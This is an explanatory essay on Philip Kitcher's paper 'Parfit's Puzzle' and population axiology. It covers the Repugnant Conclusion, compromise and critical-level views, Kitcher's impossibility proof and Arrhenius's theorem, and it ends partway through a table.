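# Kitcher's "Parfit's Puzzle" and the Repugnant Conclusion

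## Parfit's puzzle and the assumptions Kitcher uses to state it

Philip Kitcher's *Parfit's Puzzle* (2000) asks whether any formula can calculate the value of a population from the quality of its members' lives without absurd results. The question belongs to population axiology, the branch of ethics that ranks possible populations, of any size, as better or worse. It arises when people worry about overpopulation. Suppose that in three centuries a country could have either a smaller population living very well or one twice as large living somewhat less well. The question is which outcome is better, given that no one would exist in both and so neither is worse for anyone in particular.

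Two simple answers are the total view, that a population's value is the sum of the qualities of its lives, and the average view, that it is their average quality. The views always rank populations of the same size the same way, but they can disagree when the sizes differ.

### The Repugnant Conclusion

Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, started with two populations like the ones above. Everyone in A lives very well. B has twice as many people, each with a life more than half as good. On the total view B is better because it contains more well-being overall, just as two bottles more than half full hold more milk than one full bottle. The same reasoning leads from B to a still larger and worse-off C, and eventually to Z, an enormous population whose members have lives barely worth living. Parfit called the result the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of at least ten billion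 people with a very high quality of life, some much larger imaginable population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members have lives barely worth living.

Parfit asks his readers to picture a life that is barely worth living because it is uniformly poor and contains very little happiness, not because its ecstasies just about make up for its agonies.

Henry Sidgwick had anticipated part of the idea. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* notes, he wrote that utilitarians should encourage population growth past the point where average happiness is greatest. Parfit made the idea a test for moral theories and defended it against the objection that nobody will ever choose between A and Z. He replied that the choice is only technically impossible, and that we understand the case well enough to judge it because we can imagine one drab life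 and very many such lives.

### The Mere Addition Paradox

Parfit had a second argument toward the Repugnant Conclusion that does not assume the total view, so someone who dislikes the conclusion cannot escape this argument just by dropping that view. It uses A, B and an intermediate population called A+. The numbers below follow a course handout from Pomona College (2021).

| Population | Lives | Total | Average |
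|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 people at 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 |
| A+ | 100 people at 1.0 and 100 at 0.4 | 140 | 0.7 |
| B | 200 people at 0.8 | 160 | 0.8 |

A+ is A with a second group added. The extra people have lives worth living, they affect no one else, and their existence involves no social injustice. Parfit calls this mere addition and imagines the two groups living on either side of the Atlantic before anyone had crossed it. Anyone who says A+ is worse than A has to believe it would have been better if the extra people had never lived. Most people won't say that, so A+ is not worse than A.

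In the step from A+ to B, the number of people stays the same, the worse-off half gain 0.4 each, and the better-off half lose 0.2 each. B is therefore better on grounds of both equality and benefit. Anyone who denies this must hold what Parfit calls the Elitist View, on which the fortunes of the best-off count for more than those of the worst-off.

But most people also started out believing that B is worse than A. The three judgements contradict one another, because B cannot be worse than A if it is better than something that is not worse than A. Parfit named this the Mere Addition Paradox.

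The paradox does not by itself force anyone to accept the Repugnant Conclusion, and Parfit was careful not to claim that it does. When a novelist and two poets are up for the same prize, it may be that neither poet is worse than the novelist, although one poet is slightly better than the other. "Not worse than" therefore does not always carry over from step to step. C may be not worse than B, and B not worse than A, while C is worse than A. People who think that adding worthwhile lives makes a population better, and not just no worse, cannot use this reply, because "better than" does carry over.

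Parfit also built a second version that uses "better than" throughout. It starts with two very well-off groups of ten billion, improves the lives of both, and adds a vast number of people on distant planets with poor but worthwhile lives. Each later step takes a little from better-off groups and gives several times as much to equally large worse-off groups. At the end everyone has a poor life, although every step looks like an improvement.

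Parfit wanted a theory, which he called Theory X, that would handle all of this. He admitted that he had failed to find it but said he believed others could succeed.

### Kitcher's route to the problem

Kitcher thought Parfit's reasoning led instead towards a proof that nobody could succeed. His paper appeared in *Noûs* in 2000, and The Philosopher's Annual's *Past Volumes* lists it in volume XXIII, among the selections from that year's literature. According to CSLI Publications' *The Philosopher's Annual, Volume 23*, the series collects the ten best philosophy articles of each year, and each member of a nominating board proposes three.

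Kitcher had come to the puzzle through genetics. Prenatal tests let prospective parents learn something about how a child's life is likely to go before they decide whether to have the child, and his book *The Lives to Come* (1996) is largely about such decisions. Dupré (1996) reported in *On the Necessity of Practising a Benign, or Utopian, Genetics* that Kitcher held that we cannot avoid judging the probable quality of a future life. Kitcher explained that quality by three factors: whether a person can work out what is truly important to them, how far they achieve their goals, and the balance of pleasure and pain. Dupré doubted that any such criteria could apply across very different cultures. Ronald Green, in Issues in Science and Technology's *Ethical Dilemmas*, thought "quality of life" too broad a basis for reproductive decisions, because it could justify aborting female foetuses wherever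 women's lives can be expected to go badly. In the 2000 paper, Kitcher sets these practical worries aside and asks what follows if we can make such judgements at all.

Kitcher says it is quite wrong to dismiss the puzzle as a problem only for consequentialists, who judge acts by the value of the states of affairs they bring about. Most views of moral deliberation assume that people can assess the states their actions might produce. A critic may add that a state is worse if someone brought it about by, say, breaking a promise, but that is a view about what the formula should take into account, and the critic must still supply the formula. Kitcher does allow exceptions, such as someone with Robert Nozick's view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, who might find the puzzle completely unworrying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes further and extends the problem to every moral theory on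 which welfare matters at least when all other things are equal. Judging by the cases above, that seems right, because A and Z need not differ in promises, rights or anything else of that kind.

### How the scoring works

Kitcher gives each person *p* a score, *Q(p)*, for how well the person's whole life goes. Zero marks the boundary at which a life becomes worth living, and 100 is the score of the best lives we know of from history, acquaintance or fiction. The scores do not measure how far people get what they prefer, which economists often call "utility", because the people in question do not exist yet and have no preferences to consult.

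A population is then just a list of how many people live at each score, for example ten people at 80 and three at 30. Kitcher calls this a thin description. It leaves out who the people are, and he relies on Parfit's comparison of two medical programmes to justify this. One would treat pregnant women so that 1,000 children a year escape a handicap. The other would persuade women to delay conception, so that 1,000 different children are born without the handicap instead. Parfit judged the programmes equally worthwhile, and Kitcher finds Parfit's defence entirely successful.

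A value function takes a thin description and returns the value of the population. (Strictly, Kitcher needs a family of functions, because populations can have any number of distinct quality levels.) He starts with four requirements that hardly anyone would dispute:

- The order in which we list the levels makes no difference.
- Adding a level at which nobody lives makes no difference.
- If the numbers stay the same and some people's lives are better while nobody's are worse, the population is better.
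- Splitting a group into two smaller groups with the same score makes no difference.

This setup already removes some of Parfit's options. Once a single number represents each population's value, "not worse than" and "at least as good as" are equivalent, and the example of the novelist and the poets no longer helps him. Kitcher later restores some flexibility by using many value functions at once.

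### The three assumptions

The first is the Single Number Assumption. Many things make a life go well, and Kitcher assumes that we can weigh them against each other to get one real number. His main reason is that Parfit's diagrams already work this way, with the height of a block standing for quality of life. This reason is rather weak, because Parfit said that his diagrams suggest more precision than he believed in, and that there is "only rough or partial comparability". Kitcher flags the assumption as serious, and at the end of the paper he considers giving it up.

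Kitcher's next assumption, the Ratio-Scale Assumption, is that any two adequate sets of quality scores for the same lives differ only by a positive multiplier, as lengths in feet and metres do. He allows for different sets because he does not think lives have natural units of quality. Under this assumption, it makes sense to say that one life is ten times as good as another, and changing the units never reverses a comparison of totals.

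He argues for this by comparing a superb life with one that is barely worth living. Zero is fixed, so any rescaling multiplies each positive score by some positive factor. If the superb life's factor is smaller than the poor life's, repeating the rescaling shrinks the ratio between their scores until the superb life no longer counts as vastly better. If the superb life's factor is larger, repeatedly reversing the rescaling has the same effect. Since some lives are vastly better than others, the two factors must be equal.

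Kitcher calls this argument suggestive rather than completely rigorous, and it does have a gap, because the factors may change as the scores change. Rescaling could leave a score of 100 where it is and push a score of 1 towards 2 without ever passing it. The ratio would then fall from 100 towards 50 but no further, which still leaves one life vastly better than the other. Kitcher can also cite the economist Amartya Sen, who thought ratio scales particularly suited to this subject, but the assumption is better supported by its usefulness than by the proof.

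The last assumption, Full Comparability, is that once we have fixed the score of one person's life, the score of everyone else's is fixed too. Economists have often been suspicious of comparisons between people, and Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about collective choice does not use them. Kitcher thinks the usual grounds for suspicion are mostly absent here. We are checking possible lives for the things we regard as crucial to our own well-being, as people do, rather than asking whether a policy would satisfy one actual person's preferences more than another's.

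He also shows what could go wrong without the assumption. Suppose a man called Happy has a score of 100, and this fixes the score of another man, Miserable, only to within a range. Any number chosen from that range gives a new range for Happy, and repeating these steps can make the ratio between their scores almost anything. The same conclusion could then be repugnant on one permissible scoring and acceptable on another. Kitcher suspects that a weaker assumption would still produce the puzzle, but he doesn't try to find one.

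The economist Partha Dasgupta had already argued in 1993 that Parfit was wrong to assume a zero point, and that this mistake generates the whole puzzle. Kitcher reads Dasgupta as taking Parfit to assign a degree of well-being to the state of not being born. Kitcher replies that Parfit instead considers possible people whose lives vary in quality, and supposes that if the quality keeps falling, there comes a point where the life is no longer worth living.

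That answers the objection as Kitcher describes it. A smaller difficulty remains, because he also explains a negative score by saying that it would have been better if the person had not existed. This is still a comparison with non-existence, even if nobody has to put a number on not being born. A later article, *A dissolution of the repugnant conclusion*, argues more broadly that "life worth living" has several meanings, which makes it hard to decide whether the conclusion is repugnant.

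### Two formulas that fail

With the scores in place, Kitcher can test the two simple views. Both satisfy all four of his requirements.

Suppose 10¹⁰ people (ten billion) have lives at 100, for a sum of 10¹², and 10²⁰ people have lives at 0.00001, barely above zero, for a sum of 10¹⁵. The second sum is a thousand times larger, so on the total view the second population is better. Even if the lives were worse but still above zero, a large enough population would have the larger sum. Kitcher assumes that the first population is better. He concludes that an acceptable value function must sometimes rank a population with a smaller sum above one with a larger sum.

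If ten billion people with lives at 99.99999 are added to a single person with a life at 100, the average drops by almost 0.00001, so the average view implies that the addition makes things worse. It also implies that it would be worse for the ten billion to exist *instead* of the one person, even though their lives are almost indistinguishable in quality from that person's. Kitcher rejects both results and requires that a larger population with slightly lower quality should at least sometimes be better.

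Parfit had attacked averaging with similar cases. On the average view, if Eve and Adam had wonderful lives, it would be worse if a billion billion other people with lives almost as good also existed. Whether you should have a child would depend partly on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. And if the French were the best-off nation and a disease sterilised everyone else, this could count as an improvement even if the French ended up slightly worse off.

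Parfit found it absurd that adding the billion billion people would make things worse. He called it hard to believe, but "not absurd", that it would be worse if they lived in place of Eve and Adam. Kitcher passes over this distinction, and his formal requirement is about replacement, the case where Parfit's objection was weaker. This matters little so far, because the requirement is only that the larger population be better in at least one case, and ten billion lives at 99.99999 against a single life at 100 is about as easy as such a case could be.

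So the total view gives too much weight to the number of people, and the average view gives it none. Can any value function avoid both results without leading to another that is just as bad? If not, which assumption is wrong?

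## The view that a better formula solves the puzzle

The total view fails for large populations and the average view for small ones, so one natural remedy is to use each where it works. Kitcher examines this idea as the Compromise View, on which numbers count fully in small populations and average quality takes over in large ones. According to *Revisiting variable-value population principles* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2021), Thomas Hurka proposed principles of this type in 1983 and Yew-Kwang Ng gave them a full formula in 1986. Another remedy is to add up only the part of each life's quality that lies above some fixed level.

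### The Compromise View

Kitcher's simplest version uses a threshold population size, T. Below T, a population's value is the sum of the qualities of its lives. At T or above, it is T times their average quality. The two rules give the same value at exactly T people, so the value doesn't jump there.

He tests this on a sequence adapted from Parfit, which starts with ten million best lives (A) and ends with 2×10²⁰ lives at 1 (New Z). On the total view, every step is an improvement. The table gives the values on the Compromise View, in billions, for two choices of T.

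| Population | Lives | T = 10⁸ | T = 10¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10⁷ at 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A+ | 10⁷ at 100, 10⁷ at 50 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| New A | 2×10⁷ at 100, 10¹⁰ at 1 | 0.120 | 12.0 |
| New B | 4×10⁷ at 80, 2×10¹⁰ at 1 | 0.116 | 11.6 |
| New C | 8×10⁷ at 60, 4×10¹⁰ at 1 | 0.112 | 11.2 |
| New D | 16×10⁷ at 40, 8×10¹⁰ at 1 | 0.108 | 10.8 |
| New Z | 2×10²⁰ at 1 | 0.100 | 10.0 |

With T at 100 million, the march stops at A+. New A contains ten billion people at 1, who pull the average down to about 1.2, and A ranks well above New Z. If the threshold T is below about 13.3 million, the march stops sooner, because even A+ is worse than A.

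Kitcher thinks there is no single right threshold, just as there is no exact number of grains that makes a heap, so he admits a range of thresholds. One population is better than another if it is at least as good on every admissible threshold and better on at least one. If each population is better on some thresholds, neither is better outright, but one can be better to a degree, which is the share of the range on which it is better. This lets him block the progression to the Repugnant Conclusion without naming a point at which things start to get worse.

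Kitcher then says that A beats New Z as long as every admissible threshold is below 10²⁰. That doesn't follow from his formula. For any T above ten million, A is worth 10⁹ and New Z is worth T, so A is better only if T is below 10⁹. In the last column of the table, where T is 10¹⁰, the values start to fall after New A but never get back down to A's. Kitcher later assumes that T is at least 10¹⁰, and his formula then makes New Z better than A, which is the result he wanted to avoid. The mistake can be fixed by lowering the limit on T. If the poor lives score 1, T has to be less than a hundred times the number of best lives, so with Parfit's ten billion best lives, any threshold under 10¹² works.

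The repair shows how much the verdict depends on absolute population size. Kitcher compares 10⁴ lives at quality 100 with 10¹² lives at quality 0.1, for thresholds between 10¹⁰ and 10¹². The larger population ranks higher, but if both populations are multiplied by 10¹⁰, the smaller one does, although nobody's quality of life has changed. He isn't sure that this is a fault. For people who think it is, he sketches a formula based on average quality instead of headcount. Once the average falls below some level R, the sum is multiplied by 1 − R + the average.

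He says this formula meets his basic requirements, but it breaks one of them, because making everyone better off can make the population worse. If R is 2, a population at 0.1 is worth −0.09 per person, and a population of the same size at 0.4 is worth −0.24 per person.

### What averaging does to large populations

Parfit began his case against the Compromise View by comparing two hells. In one, ten people suffer intensely for fifty years. In the other, ten million people suffer for fifty years minus a day. Parfit thought the larger hell was worse, and Kitcher points out that his formula gives the same result.

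The formula has a problem when two hellish populations are both above the threshold. Suppose ten billion people live at −100, and another ten billion then come into existence at −90. The average rises from −100 to −95, so the formula counts the extra ten billion appalling lives as an improvement. Kitcher calls this case the Two Large Hells. To fix this, he goes back to plain addition whenever the sum is negative.

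But that fix doesn't help with a large population that is mostly happy. Suppose ten billion people have the best lives, T is also ten billion, and we can add either 10 people at −100 or 1,000 people at 90. The ten miserable people are each 200 points below the average, for a total of 2,000. The thousand happy people are each only 10 points below it, but their total is 10,000. They lower the average about five times as much, so on the formula it is better to add the miserable people. Kitcher calls this the Really Absurd Conclusion, and it is hard to see how anyone could accept it.

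Ng's formula has the same defect. It multiplies average quality by a number that grows ever more slowly as the population grows. A worked case in Arrhenius's *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000) starts with one person whose quality of life is 100. Adding two people at 1 gives a value of about 92, while adding one person at −1 gives about 94. So adding people with bad lives can be better than adding a larger number with lives worth living, a kind of result Arrhenius calls the Sadistic Conclusion.

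Theodore Sider's variant discounts individual lives instead of the population's size. It ranks the good lives from best to worst and gives each one less weight than the one before. Adding a good life then never makes things worse, but Arrhenius shows that the rule favours the best-off to an extreme degree. Suppose the best life counts in full and each later life gets half the weight of the one before. Two people with welfare levels of 60 and 35 are then worth 77.5, while two people at 50 are worth only 75, although the equal pair has the higher total welfare. Sider didn't endorse the rule, largely for this reason.

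Kitcher's other objection involves no suffering. Compare ten billion best lives with a thousand times as many best lives plus one life that falls just short of the best. The second population has a very slightly lower average, so it is worse on the Compromise View. Kitcher thinks only someone already committed to averaging would accept this. He also imagines creating a second group of people, cut off from the first, whose lives are just as good except for a mild attack of dyspepsia or some coughing at a concert. This group would be extremely valuable on its own, so he can't see how its existence could make things worse. He bases one of the principles in his later proof on this thought.

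Defenders can make the bad cases rarer. Ng admitted that his formula sometimes counts adding good lives as a loss, but replied that with a gentler discount this happens only when the population is already very large or the newcomers are much worse off than everyone else. Arrhenius notes that the formula then behaves more like the total view and gives results close to the Repugnant Conclusion. Kitcher's version has the same trade-off. Raising T exempts more populations from averaging, but it also means that New Z beats more populations of best lives.

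Bossert and colleagues proved that this conflict arises across a broad class of formulas that includes Hurka's and Ng's. They assumed that inequality within a fixed group matters less and less as the rest of the population grows, and showed that any formula in the class that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion implies the Sadistic Conclusion. This theorem alone wouldn't have persuaded Kitcher, who thinks some "sadistic" verdicts are correct. He would rather add one life barely below zero than an enormous number barely above it. His own example is more damaging because in it a formula ranks lives at −100 above lives at 90.

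### Critical levels

The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson defend critical-level utilitarianism, which subtracts a fixed level above zero from the quality of each life before adding up the total. If the level is 20, a life at 100 adds 80 and a life at 1 subtracts 19. New Z then has an enormous negative value, so critical-level utilitarianism avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.

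A similar conclusion still follows just above the level, since enough lives at 20.1 will outrank any number of the best lives. Defenders reply that this isn't repugnant, because lives at 20.1 are well worth living. The reply still appears in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025), which mentions that someone might not mind such a result if the level is high enough.

Kitcher's objection concerns lives just below the level. The table ranks six populations from best to worst, with the critical level at 20.

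| Population | Value |
|---|---|
| 8.1 trillion lives at 20.1 | 810 billion |
| 10 billion lives at 100 | 800 billion |
| One life at 20.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 billion lives at 100 and 8.1 trillion at 19.9 | −10 billion |
| 6.67 billion lives at −100 | −800 billion |
| 8.1 trillion lives at 19.9 | −810 billion |

If the 8.1 trillion people live at level 20.1, they alone rank above ten billion of the best lives. If they live at 19.9, they and those ten billion best lives together rank below a single life at 20.1, and the 8.1 trillion alone rank below billions of people in intense suffering. Yet the difference between 20.1 and 19.9 could be slightly heavier traffic or the loss of a few great musical works. Kitcher calls this the Ludicrous Conclusion.

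Some of the swing comes from the number of people, not from critical levels. If 8.1 trillion people lose 0.2 each, they lose 1.62 trillion points in total, which is more than ten billion of the best lives contain even on the total view. The change of sign is peculiar to critical levels, and that part of the objection seems very strong. On such a view, no number of lives at 19.9 is better than an empty world, although the people living them are glad to have been born.

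### A band of levels

John Broome argued in 1992 that a single critical level is hard to identify and justify. Blackorby and Donaldson responded that year by replacing the single level with an interval (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga 2025, *The structure of critical sets*). Kitcher developed his own version before learning of theirs. In his example the interval runs from 20 to 25, and one population is better than another only if it has the higher value at every level in the interval. If the ranking depends on the level, he calls the populations roughly equivalent, though he lets readers substitute "neither better nor worse".

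This makes it what Bossert and colleagues call a critical-range view. Critical-band views require only that a population be at least as good at every level. The two kinds of view differ at the edges of the interval, which doesn't affect any of Kitcher's examples.

The band does help. With it, 8.1 trillion lives at 20.1 are only roughly equivalent to the ten billion best lives, no longer better. To be better, they would have to be at 25.1, which is more than five points above 19.9 and too large a gap to be explained by traffic.

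Kitcher also says that the band makes the single life at 20.1 roughly equivalent to the ten billion best lives combined with 8.1 trillion at 19.9. He concedes too much here, because on his own definition the single life still scores higher at every level, by ten billion points at level 20 and by about 40 trillion at level 25. The band softens the contrast that made the ranking look ludicrous, but it doesn't change the ranking.

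He has three reasons for thinking that the band fails anyway:

- 8.1 trillion lives at 20.1 are better than 8.1 trillion at 19.9 together with ten billion best lives, at every level in the band.
- 8.1 trillion lives at 20.1 and 8.1 trillion at 24.9 are each roughly equivalent to the ten billion best lives. But they differ from each other by about 39 trillion points, and the best lives are worth at most 0.8 trillion.
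- 8.1 trillion lives at 19.9 are still worse than 6.4 billion lives at −100.

Bands rank the lives at 20.1 above the mixed population, but this is weak evidence against bands, because the total view gives the same ranking. For every best life gained, 810 people lose 0.2 points each, or 162 points in total, so the ranking is not obviously wrong.

The comparison with intense suffering is more serious, but it depends on where the band starts. If the band ran from 0 to 25, the 8.1 trillion lives at 19.9 would not be worse than the 6.4 billion lives in agony. But they wouldn't be better either, which many people will still find hard to believe.

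### Replies to objections of this kind

No defender of critical levels or ranges appears to have answered Kitcher by name, but the objection has turned up again. Thornley (2022), in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, describes two lives that differ only by a gumdrop's worth of pleasure and a hangnail's worth of pain. On any view with a single critical level, there is such a pair for which enough of the better lives outrank any population of wonderful lives, while enough of the worse lives rank below any population of awful ones. Thornley calls this Maximal Repugnance. Setting the level high, as some defenders suggest, makes it easier to accept the ranking of the better lives but harder to accept the ranking of the worse lives, which are then clearly good for the people living them.

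Some defenders of ranges have a better answer. Wlodek Rabinowicz suggests that lives across a wide range may be neither good nor bad for the people who live them. A life barely worth living is then much better than a life barely worth not living, so a hangnail couldn't take someone from one to the other. *The mere addition paradox, parity and critical-level utilitarianism* links ranges to parity (two things are on a par if they are comparable but neither is better and they aren't equally good) and suggests that the boundaries of the range are not exact.

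Ranges have a problem that Broome called greediness. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 4, and the population is one person at 20. Lowering that person to 19 and adding someone at 2 looks bad, but the new population is not worse than the old one, because the two can't be ranked. In Thornley's presentation, the first person's life can keep getting worse until it is terrible, and the result is still not worse than the original population if enough people at 2 have been added. Kitcher raised an early form of this worry when he complained about populations that are "roughly equivalent" to the same thing but trillions of points apart. Rabinowicz, Johann Frick and Johan Gustafsson accept greediness, but Thornley doesn't, and instead gives up assigning each life a single number.

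A newer proposal keeps one critical level but, when populations differ in size, ranks one above the other only if it scores higher by some margin. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025), in *Population ethics with thresholds*, show that a margin proportional to the difference in size gives the familiar bands. Kitcher's band from 20 to 25, for example, is equivalent to a level of 22.5 with a margin of 2.5 per extra person. They also introduce a margin that stays constant whatever the difference in size. With the level at 20, a constant margin above ten billion would stop the single life at 20.1 from outranking the mixed population in the table. But the Ludicrous Conclusion still follows for larger populations, because multiplying the mixed population by a large enough number makes its deficit exceed any fixed margin.

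Bossert and colleagues acknowledge that critical-level views have critics, but reply that no rival principle is clearly superior, because so many plausible conditions on population change conflict with one another. This is a fair defence of critical levels against other formulas, but not against Kitcher's suspicion that every formula will fail.

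## The view that no formula can work

Kitcher tries to prove that suspicion. He turns the lessons of the failed formulas into a set of principles that each look hard to deny, and argues that no value function can satisfy them all.

### The principles

The principles compare other populations with a large number, N, of best lives, and they use a small step in quality, s. Kitcher leaves both numbers open, but for illustration this report sets N at ten billion and s at 0.1, so "the best lives" means ten billion people at 100. A population has positive value if it is better than an empty world and negative value if it is worse.

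| Principle | Content |
|---|---|
| NRC | Lives above zero but no higher than 0.1 are worse than the best lives, however many there are. |
| NAV | Adding any number of lives at 99.9 or slightly higher to the best lives doesn't make things worse. |
| REP | If adding such lives doesn't make things worse, some number of nearly best lives would be better than the best lives. |
| BAS | Some number of lives at 99.9 is better than the best lives. |
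| NCL | If some number of lives at one level is better than the best lives, some number of lives 0.1 lower has positive value. |
| DVA | If lives at some level are worse than the best lives however many there are, adding any number of them to the best lives makes things worse. |
| CIV | If adding lives at some level to the best lives always makes things worse, any number of those lives has negative value on its own. |

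NRC is Parfit's verdict on the Repugnant Conclusion. To support NAV, Kitcher adapts Parfit's case of the disease that spares only the French. He imagines a large population in SuperFrance with the best lives, and a vastly larger population elsewhere whose lives are just as good except for some trivial discomfort. He thinks it would hardly be an improvement if only SuperFrance survived. REP is the further claim that if nearly best lives make a world better, enough of them could make up for the loss of the best ones. NAV and REP are together meant to imply BAS.

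NCL comes from the Ludicrous Conclusion. If enough lives at 20.1 could outweigh the best lives, then some number of lives at 20, where the traffic is slightly worse, must be better than nothing.

Kitcher combines DVA and CIV to get a result he calls NEG. Suppose that any number of lives at some level is worse than the best lives. By DVA, adding such lives to the best lives always makes things worse, and it then follows by CIV that any number of them has negative value on its own.

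### The proof

The proof starts at the top of the scale and works down.

1. By BAS, some number of lives at 99.9 is better than the best lives.
2. By NCL, some number of lives at 99.8 therefore has positive value.
3. By NEG, if lives at 99.8 were worse than the best lives however many there were, every number of them would have negative value. Step 2 rules that out, so some number of lives at 99.8 is better than the best lives.
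4. The same reasoning leads from 99.8 to 99.7, and so on. After 998 rounds, some number of lives at 0.1 is better than the best lives, which contradicts NRC.

Step 3 contains a small slip. NEG implies only that some number of lives at 99.8 is *at least as good as* the best lives, but Kitcher writes "better", which he needs in order to use NCL again. The easiest repair is to let NCL start from "at least as good". This fits his own argument for NCL, where he describes the best lives as "equivalent or inferior". The proof can also be repaired without changing NCL. If some number of lives at 99.8 is at least as good as the best lives, the same number at 99.85 is better, because everyone is better off. The proof then goes down by 0.05 a round and still reaches the bottom.

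BAS has a similar gap. NAV and REP guarantee only that lives at *some* level from 99.9 up to 100 can outweigh the best lives, and that level might be 99.95. Smaller steps fix this, and Kitcher thinks BAS is plausible in its own right. With these repairs the theorem is valid, so anyone who wants a formula has to reject at least one of the principles.

### Why Kitcher denies that this is a heap paradox

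A proof that moves from wonderful lives to barely good ones in hundreds of tiny steps looks suspiciously like the paradox of the heap, or sorites. Removing one grain from a heap never seems to stop it from being a heap, yet removing enough of them one by one leaves no heap. A common reply is that the premise about single grains isn't fully true.

Kitcher agrees that this reply would threaten a premise like "if enough lives at one level can outweigh the best lives, so can enough lives slightly below it". In his doctoral thesis, *Future Generations*, Arrhenius (2000) proves a theorem from a closely related premise, but admits that the theorem won't convince many people, because those who reject the Repugnant Conclusion will probably reject his premise too.

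NCL is weaker because it allows that lives at 50 can outweigh the best lives while lives at 49.9 can't. But it rules out lives at 49.9 being so bad that no number of them is better than an empty world. Kitcher thinks NCL is fully true, because a difference as small as a cough at a concert can't matter that much.

He is right about NCL taken alone, but NEG brings the heap-like premise back. Given NEG, at every level on the scale, either enough lives can match the best lives or any number of them is worse than nothing. NCL rules out a fall from the first kind of level to the second in a single small step, and since NEG leaves no kind in between, NCL then rules out any fall at all. Whether there really is no kind in between depends on DVA and CIV.

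### The case for and against DVA

Kitcher expects readers to doubt CIV most, but DVA looks more doubtful. Together with NRC, DVA implies that adding people with barely good lives to a world of best lives makes that world worse, which contradicts Parfit's mere addition step.

If we also accept CIV, any number of barely good lives is worse than an empty world, even when nobody better off exists. This follows directly from NRC and NEG. Kitcher found the same feature of critical levels "surely perplexing", since the people living these lives are glad to have been born and aren't mistaken about their own lives. Anyone who shares his reaction has a reason to give up DVA or CIV that doesn't depend on the 998 rounds of induction.

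Kitcher defends DVA by arguing that a world full of excellent lives seems to get worse if people with very poor lives join it, which is part of the appeal of averaging. DVA counts lives as "very poor" if no number of them could outweigh the best lives. For lives above that level, the number of people still matters. Kitcher therefore thinks DVA keeps what is plausible in both the total view and the average view.

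This has some support, including from Parfit. Arrhenius quotes a referee's report in which Parfit wrote that most people have no trouble ranking A+ below A when the added people's lives are barely worth living. Ng and the defenders of critical levels would also give up the claim that adding good lives never makes things worse, but their reason is that doing so avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, which isn't much of an independent reason.

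DVA moves from the claim that these lives could never outweigh the best ones to the claim that they make things worse. This leaves out the possibility that they add a little value but never enough. Even if no number of good sandwiches is worth a friendship, a sandwich doesn't make a friendship worse.

A simple formula shows that this possibility is consistent with the other principles. The formula adds up all the qualities of 50 or more and all the negative ones, then adds S/(1 + S), where S is the sum of the positive qualities below 50. This last term grows with each extra life of this kind but never reaches 1.

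- NRC holds, because any number of lives at 0.1 is worth less than 1 and the best lives are worth a trillion.
- BAS holds, because eleven billion lives at 99.9 are worth about 1.1 trillion.
- NCL holds, because only lives at 50 or above can outweigh the best lives, and lives 0.1 lower still have positive value.
- CIV holds, because only lives below zero make a world of best lives worse, and they have negative value on their own too.
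- DVA fails, and NEG with it. No number of lives at 49 can outweigh the best lives, but adding them makes things slightly better.

The formula also meets Kitcher's four basic requirements. It shows that the theorem fails without DVA, though it isn't a serious candidate for Theory X, because it ranks one life at 50 above any number of lives at 49.9.

Dropping DVA doesn't require that ugly jump at 50, either. If the discount in Sider's formula is so gentle that the ten-billionth person still counts about half as much as the first, the formula also breaks only DVA and NEG. Only lives above about 50 can then outweigh the best lives, and there is no sudden drop at that level. The formula still has the fault of favouring the best-off to an extreme degree, but none of Kitcher's principles forbids that.

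### The case for and against CIV

Kitcher defends CIV with another story about galaxies. Suppose some number of lives at a certain level would have positive value on their own, and that they are created in a new galaxy, far from the best lives. The result is an excellent world plus another that is better than nothing, and it is hard to see how that could be worse than the excellent world alone. So lives that always make things worse when added can't have positive value on their own.

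It's a good argument, but it also works against DVA. If the new galaxy is full of people whose lives are barely worth living, and it would be better than nothing on its own, then adding it can't make things worse, and DVA is false. Kitcher can keep both principles only if a galaxy of people who are glad to be alive is worse than an empty one.

He also tries to construct a formula that breaks CIV, and finds that it goes badly wrong. When everyone has the same quality of life, the formula adds the qualities up. In mixed populations, it discounts the poorer lives according to how far they fall short of the best, and lives that fall far enough short count as negative. Suppose that a life at 49 subtracts 2 points when there are best lives in the population. A trillion people at 49 are worth 49 trillion on their own. If ten billion best lives are added, those lives contribute 1 trillion and the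 lives at 49 subtract 2 trillion, so the total is −1 trillion. It is absurd that adding ten billion superb lives should lower the total by 50 trillion.

Kitcher admits that this may not be the right way to violate CIV, and a better one exists. The disaster happens because the value of poor lives adds up without limit when no better lives are present. Suppose instead that lives between 0 and 50 can never be worth more than 1 in total when they are alone, and that when better lives are also present they subtract at most 1, depending on how far they fall short of 50. Adding the best lives is then always an improvement. CIV fails, but the other principles in the table and the four basic requirements hold.

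But this formula has the same jump at 50, and it is hard to explain why lives that are good on their own should become harmful when someone better off exists in another galaxy. CIV seems fairly secure, and certainly more secure than DVA.

### Arrhenius's theorem and the Sadistic Conclusion

In the same year, Arrhenius published an impossibility theorem that doesn't need DVA. He proved that no ranking of all populations can meet these six conditions:

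- If two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than anyone in the other, the first is better.
- If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than everyone else, it is at least as bad to add a larger number who are worse off still.
- For some number *q*, adding *q* very good lives and one life slightly below zero is at least as good as adding *q* + 1 barely good lives.
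- The ranking avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.
- An unequal population is never better than an equal one of the same size with a higher average.
- The ranking avoids the Sadistic Conclusion, so adding bad lives is never better than adding lives worth living.

The proof ranks populations in a cycle. Lives at 1, 2, 3 and 4 count as barely good, and lives at 100 count as very good. Let *p* be a number of lives at 100 that together are at least as good as any number of barely good lives, let *q* be as in the third condition, and let *m* be a very large number. Each population in the table is then at least as good as the one below it.

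| Population | Why it is at least as good as the next |
|---|---|
| *p* + *q* + *m* people at 2 | It is equal and has a higher average. |
| *p* + *q* people at 100, *m* at 1 | Otherwise the Sadistic Conclusion follows. |
| *p* + *q* people at 100, one just below zero | The *q* very good lives make up for the bad one. |
| *p* people at 100, *q* + 1 at 4 | See below. |
| *p* people at 100, *q* + *m* at 3 | |

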